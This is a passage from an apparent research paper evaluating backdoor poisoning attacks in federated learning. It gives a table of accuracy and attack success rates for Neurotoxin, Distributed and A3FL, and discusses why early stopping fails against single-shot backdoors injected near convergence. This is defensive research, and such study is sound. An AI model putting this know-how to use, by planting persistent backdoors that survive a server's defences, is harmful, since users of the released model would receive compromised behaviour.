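| Attack | Accuracy, all weights | ASR, all weights | Accuracy, LoRA rank 2 | ASR, LoRA rank 2 |
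|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 29 | 12 | 53 |
| Neurotoxin | 7 | 30 | 13 | 52 |
| Distributed | 6 | 33 | 13 | 51 |
| A3FL | 6 | 26 | 13 | 28 |

Under the baseline attack, a server that stopped training at 95% accuracy would have released a model with almost no backdoor, because the ASR had not yet begun to rise. The margin is much smaller for A3FL at rank 2, where the backdoor takes only about twice as long to learn as the main task.

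A model trained from scratch, unlike this pre-trained one, may need hundreds of rounds to become accurate, which could give even a slow attack enough time. Also, the evidence Vuillod and colleagues cite for early stopping as a defence comes from language models trained in one place, not from federated learning.

Early stopping does not protect against a single-shot attack near convergence, when a server would normally stop training, because it also ends the benign updates that would erase the backdoor. If the server then releases the model, the backdoor keeps working for as long as people use that version.

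The server could run extra clean rounds before release, but it may not know how many it needs, especially since some single-shot backdoors fade and then recover. Extra rounds also give a continuous attacker more time, unless only trusted clients take part. Early stopping is not an option for systems such as mobile keyboards, which have to keep learning from new data.
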